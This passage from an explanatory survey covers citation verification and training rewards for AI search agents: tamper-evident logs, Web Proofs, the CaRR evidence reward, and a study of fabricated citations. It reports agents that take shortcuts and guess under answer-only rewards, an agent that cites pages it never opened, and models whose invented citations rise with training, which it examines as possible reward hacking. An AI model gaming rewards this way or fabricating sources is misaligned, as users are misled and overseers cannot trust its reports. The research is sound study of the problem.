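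1. For each action, store the details together with hashes of any retrieved content. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes.
2. Include the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain.
3. Combine the hashes of every 100 entries into one and publish it on a blockchain, where the log's owner cannot replace it.

The researchers tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only changes to the last entry. Combining the hashes in batches caught those changes too, but exposing a complete alternative version of the log required publishing the hashes. Recording an entry took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary log. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network.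 *NovaFabric* also combines established methods of this kind to seal the record of an agent's session.

These logs reveal later changes, but they don't prove that an entry was originally true or that the recorder captured every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that someone has to keep each page's content, because it can't be recovered from its hash.

Proving that a page came from a particular website requires evidence from the connection. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) use "Web Proofs", which are certified transcripts of an encrypted exchange with a named server. They built a trading agent that produces proofs for each decision, and found that a call with a Web Proof typically took less than three times as long as a direct one. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a related design that can prove that a server's response contained certain data without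 revealing the rest, which could help with pages behind a login.

A Web Proof for the history society's page would show that the society's server delivered the sentence about 1934. A proof would be just as valid if the server had delivered a captcha instead. The proof also would not show that the sentence reached the model, because a tool might have cut it first. Grigor and colleagues also apply their method to calls to language models, and a proof of such a call could show that the sentence was in the model's input. The model might still have answered from memory.

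Some vendors sign parts of a run themselves. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that its service can recognise that reasoning when a customer sends it back. This protects the continuity of a conversation, but it doesn't give outsiders independent proof of where a page came from.

### When training rewards only the answer

Developers often train search agents on questions with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a question contains five clues, an agent that checks two and guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that checks all five. An agent that admits its search failed gets the same 0 as one that answers wrongly, which is also true of tests scored this way.

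Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, tested what happens when the reward also depends on cited evidence. Their method, CaRR, splits each training question into separate conditions. For a film question, these might be that a certain person directed the film and that this person was born in a certain city. A condition earns credit only if:

1. the final response names every person, place or thing that the condition refers to;
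2. the text the agent received from its cited pages during the run fully supports the condition; and
3. supported conditions connect it to the final answer.

The evidence score is the share of conditions that pass, divided by the best share among the agent's attempts at that question. The reward is then:

> reward = correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × evidence score)

The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is for the BrowseComp test. The other columns are averages over a group of BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the model answered correctly. These questions had an average of 10.1 conditions each.

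| Training | Accuracy | Pages cited | Conditions supported | Supported and connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 20.5% | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Plus reward for the answer | 18.9% | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Plus reward for the answer and evidence | 24.8% | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

When training rewarded only the answer, the agent cited fewer pages and supported fewer conditions, even when it was right. It tended to settle on an answer from the last few clues without checking the others. These shortcuts worked better when the agent could process only half as much text, the same limit as in training. Under that limit, the answer reward alone raised accuracy from 12.2% to 16.0%, and adding the evidence reward raised it to 17.9%.

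The balance between the two rewards affects accuracy. In a smaller model, raising the weight of the evidence reward from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on all four tests, from 50.2% to 42.4% on one of them. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the third requirement, agents collected facts that satisfied individual conditions but had nothing to do with the answer.

CaRR still partly rewards guessing, because it gives 0.7 to a correct answer without any evidence, while TRACER would give that answer nothing. Evidence rewards reduce the problem but don't solve it, since even the best CaRR agent left about a third of the conditions unsupported on questions it answered correctly.

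For long reports, where no single answer is correct, developers can reward the citations directly. The research agent DR Tulu stores each search result under an ID. Its citation reward depends partly on whether the cited IDs exist and partly on whether a judge finds that the stored snippets support the claims (*DR Tulu*, 2025). A claim that needs a citation but has none scores zero for support. *DEEPRUBRIC* combines similar parts, weighting content at 0.6 and format at 0.4. Its judge can rate a claim as fully supported if the snippet contains most of the information, so a claim with one wrong detail might pass.

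DR Tulu's reward also gives no credit for opening a page. This may help explain why, in the audit by Singha Roy and colleagues, the agent opened almost none of the pages it cited.

### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to represent. If training rewards answers that look well sourced, and nobody checks the sources, a model could learn to invent them. Naboulsi tested this idea in the pre-registered study whose judge was discussed above.

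The study tested three families of open models at four stages of training: the base model, after training to imitate example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and the final release. The 12 models answered 900 questions in law, medicine and other academic fields without web access. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third obscure ones, and the rest had no correct citation. Each model answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers.

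For questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final ones. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for these questions, because the works exist but a model is unlikely to remember them. The data did not support this prediction, and three more models added later did not change the result.

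The wording of the prompt had a clearer effect. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate in the further-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%. A prompt that asked for a similarly long answer without mentioning sources gave a rate of about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. In the three original base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because they often cited nothing. A fourth base model, added later, behaved more like the further-trained models.

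Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model that used only features such as the number of citations and how plausible they appeared. It scored the final model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counts citations without checking them would therefore give higher scores to the models that fabricate more.

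This makes reward hacking plausible, but the models may have been following a request for sources they didn't have. Most of the rise in fabrication also appeared after the imitation stage, before training on preferences, which weakens the case for reward as the main cause. Separating the explanations requires changing the reward during training. Zhang and colleagues did this and found less support when only the answer was rewarded, but they did not measure invented citations. Agents that can search may also behave differently from these models.

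### What to do with a flagged claim

Once a check has flagged a claim, the agent or its developer has several options:

| Option | When it makes sense | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Search again | The claim matters and a page could settle it | Takes time, and the agent may accept the first page that agrees |
| Narrow the claim | A source supports part of it | The answer becomes less specific |
| Mark it as recalled | It is useful background that no visited page confirms | The reader has to check it |
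| Delete it | It is a minor detail | True statements disappear too |
| Decline to answer | The flagged claim is the main answer | The user gets no answer |

To check whether Tobias Renn designed the lighthouse, the agent should first search for the designer, including sources that name someone else. If it finds nothing, it could write: "I recall that Tobias Renn designed the lighthouse, but I found no page that confirms this." Replacing the link with another working one, as urlhealth allows, would be enough only if the new page names Renn as the designer.

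Deleting all 175 claims flagged by the example checker in the previous section would reduce the unsupported share from 10% to 1.8%, but it would also remove a tenth of the supported claims. Searching again before deleting anything would save some of those supported claims.

Telling a model that it may abstain also reduces coverage. In Naboulsi's study, 67.7% of answers to the plain question included a citation, but only 31.9% did when the prompt added that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Some of the lost citations would have been fabricated, so readers lose less than the drop suggests. The document experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues and the changes Hirsch and colleagues made to AI-Q both suggest that stricter instructions need not cut much from a report when the agent has good sources.

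TRACER's format requires evidence from a tool for every sentence, so it cannot represent a claim the agent recalls from memory. A version for web agents could add "recalled" as a fourth relation. A recalled sentence would get a smaller reward than a supported one, so the agent would still have a reason to search, but including one would not reduce the reward for the whole answer to zero.
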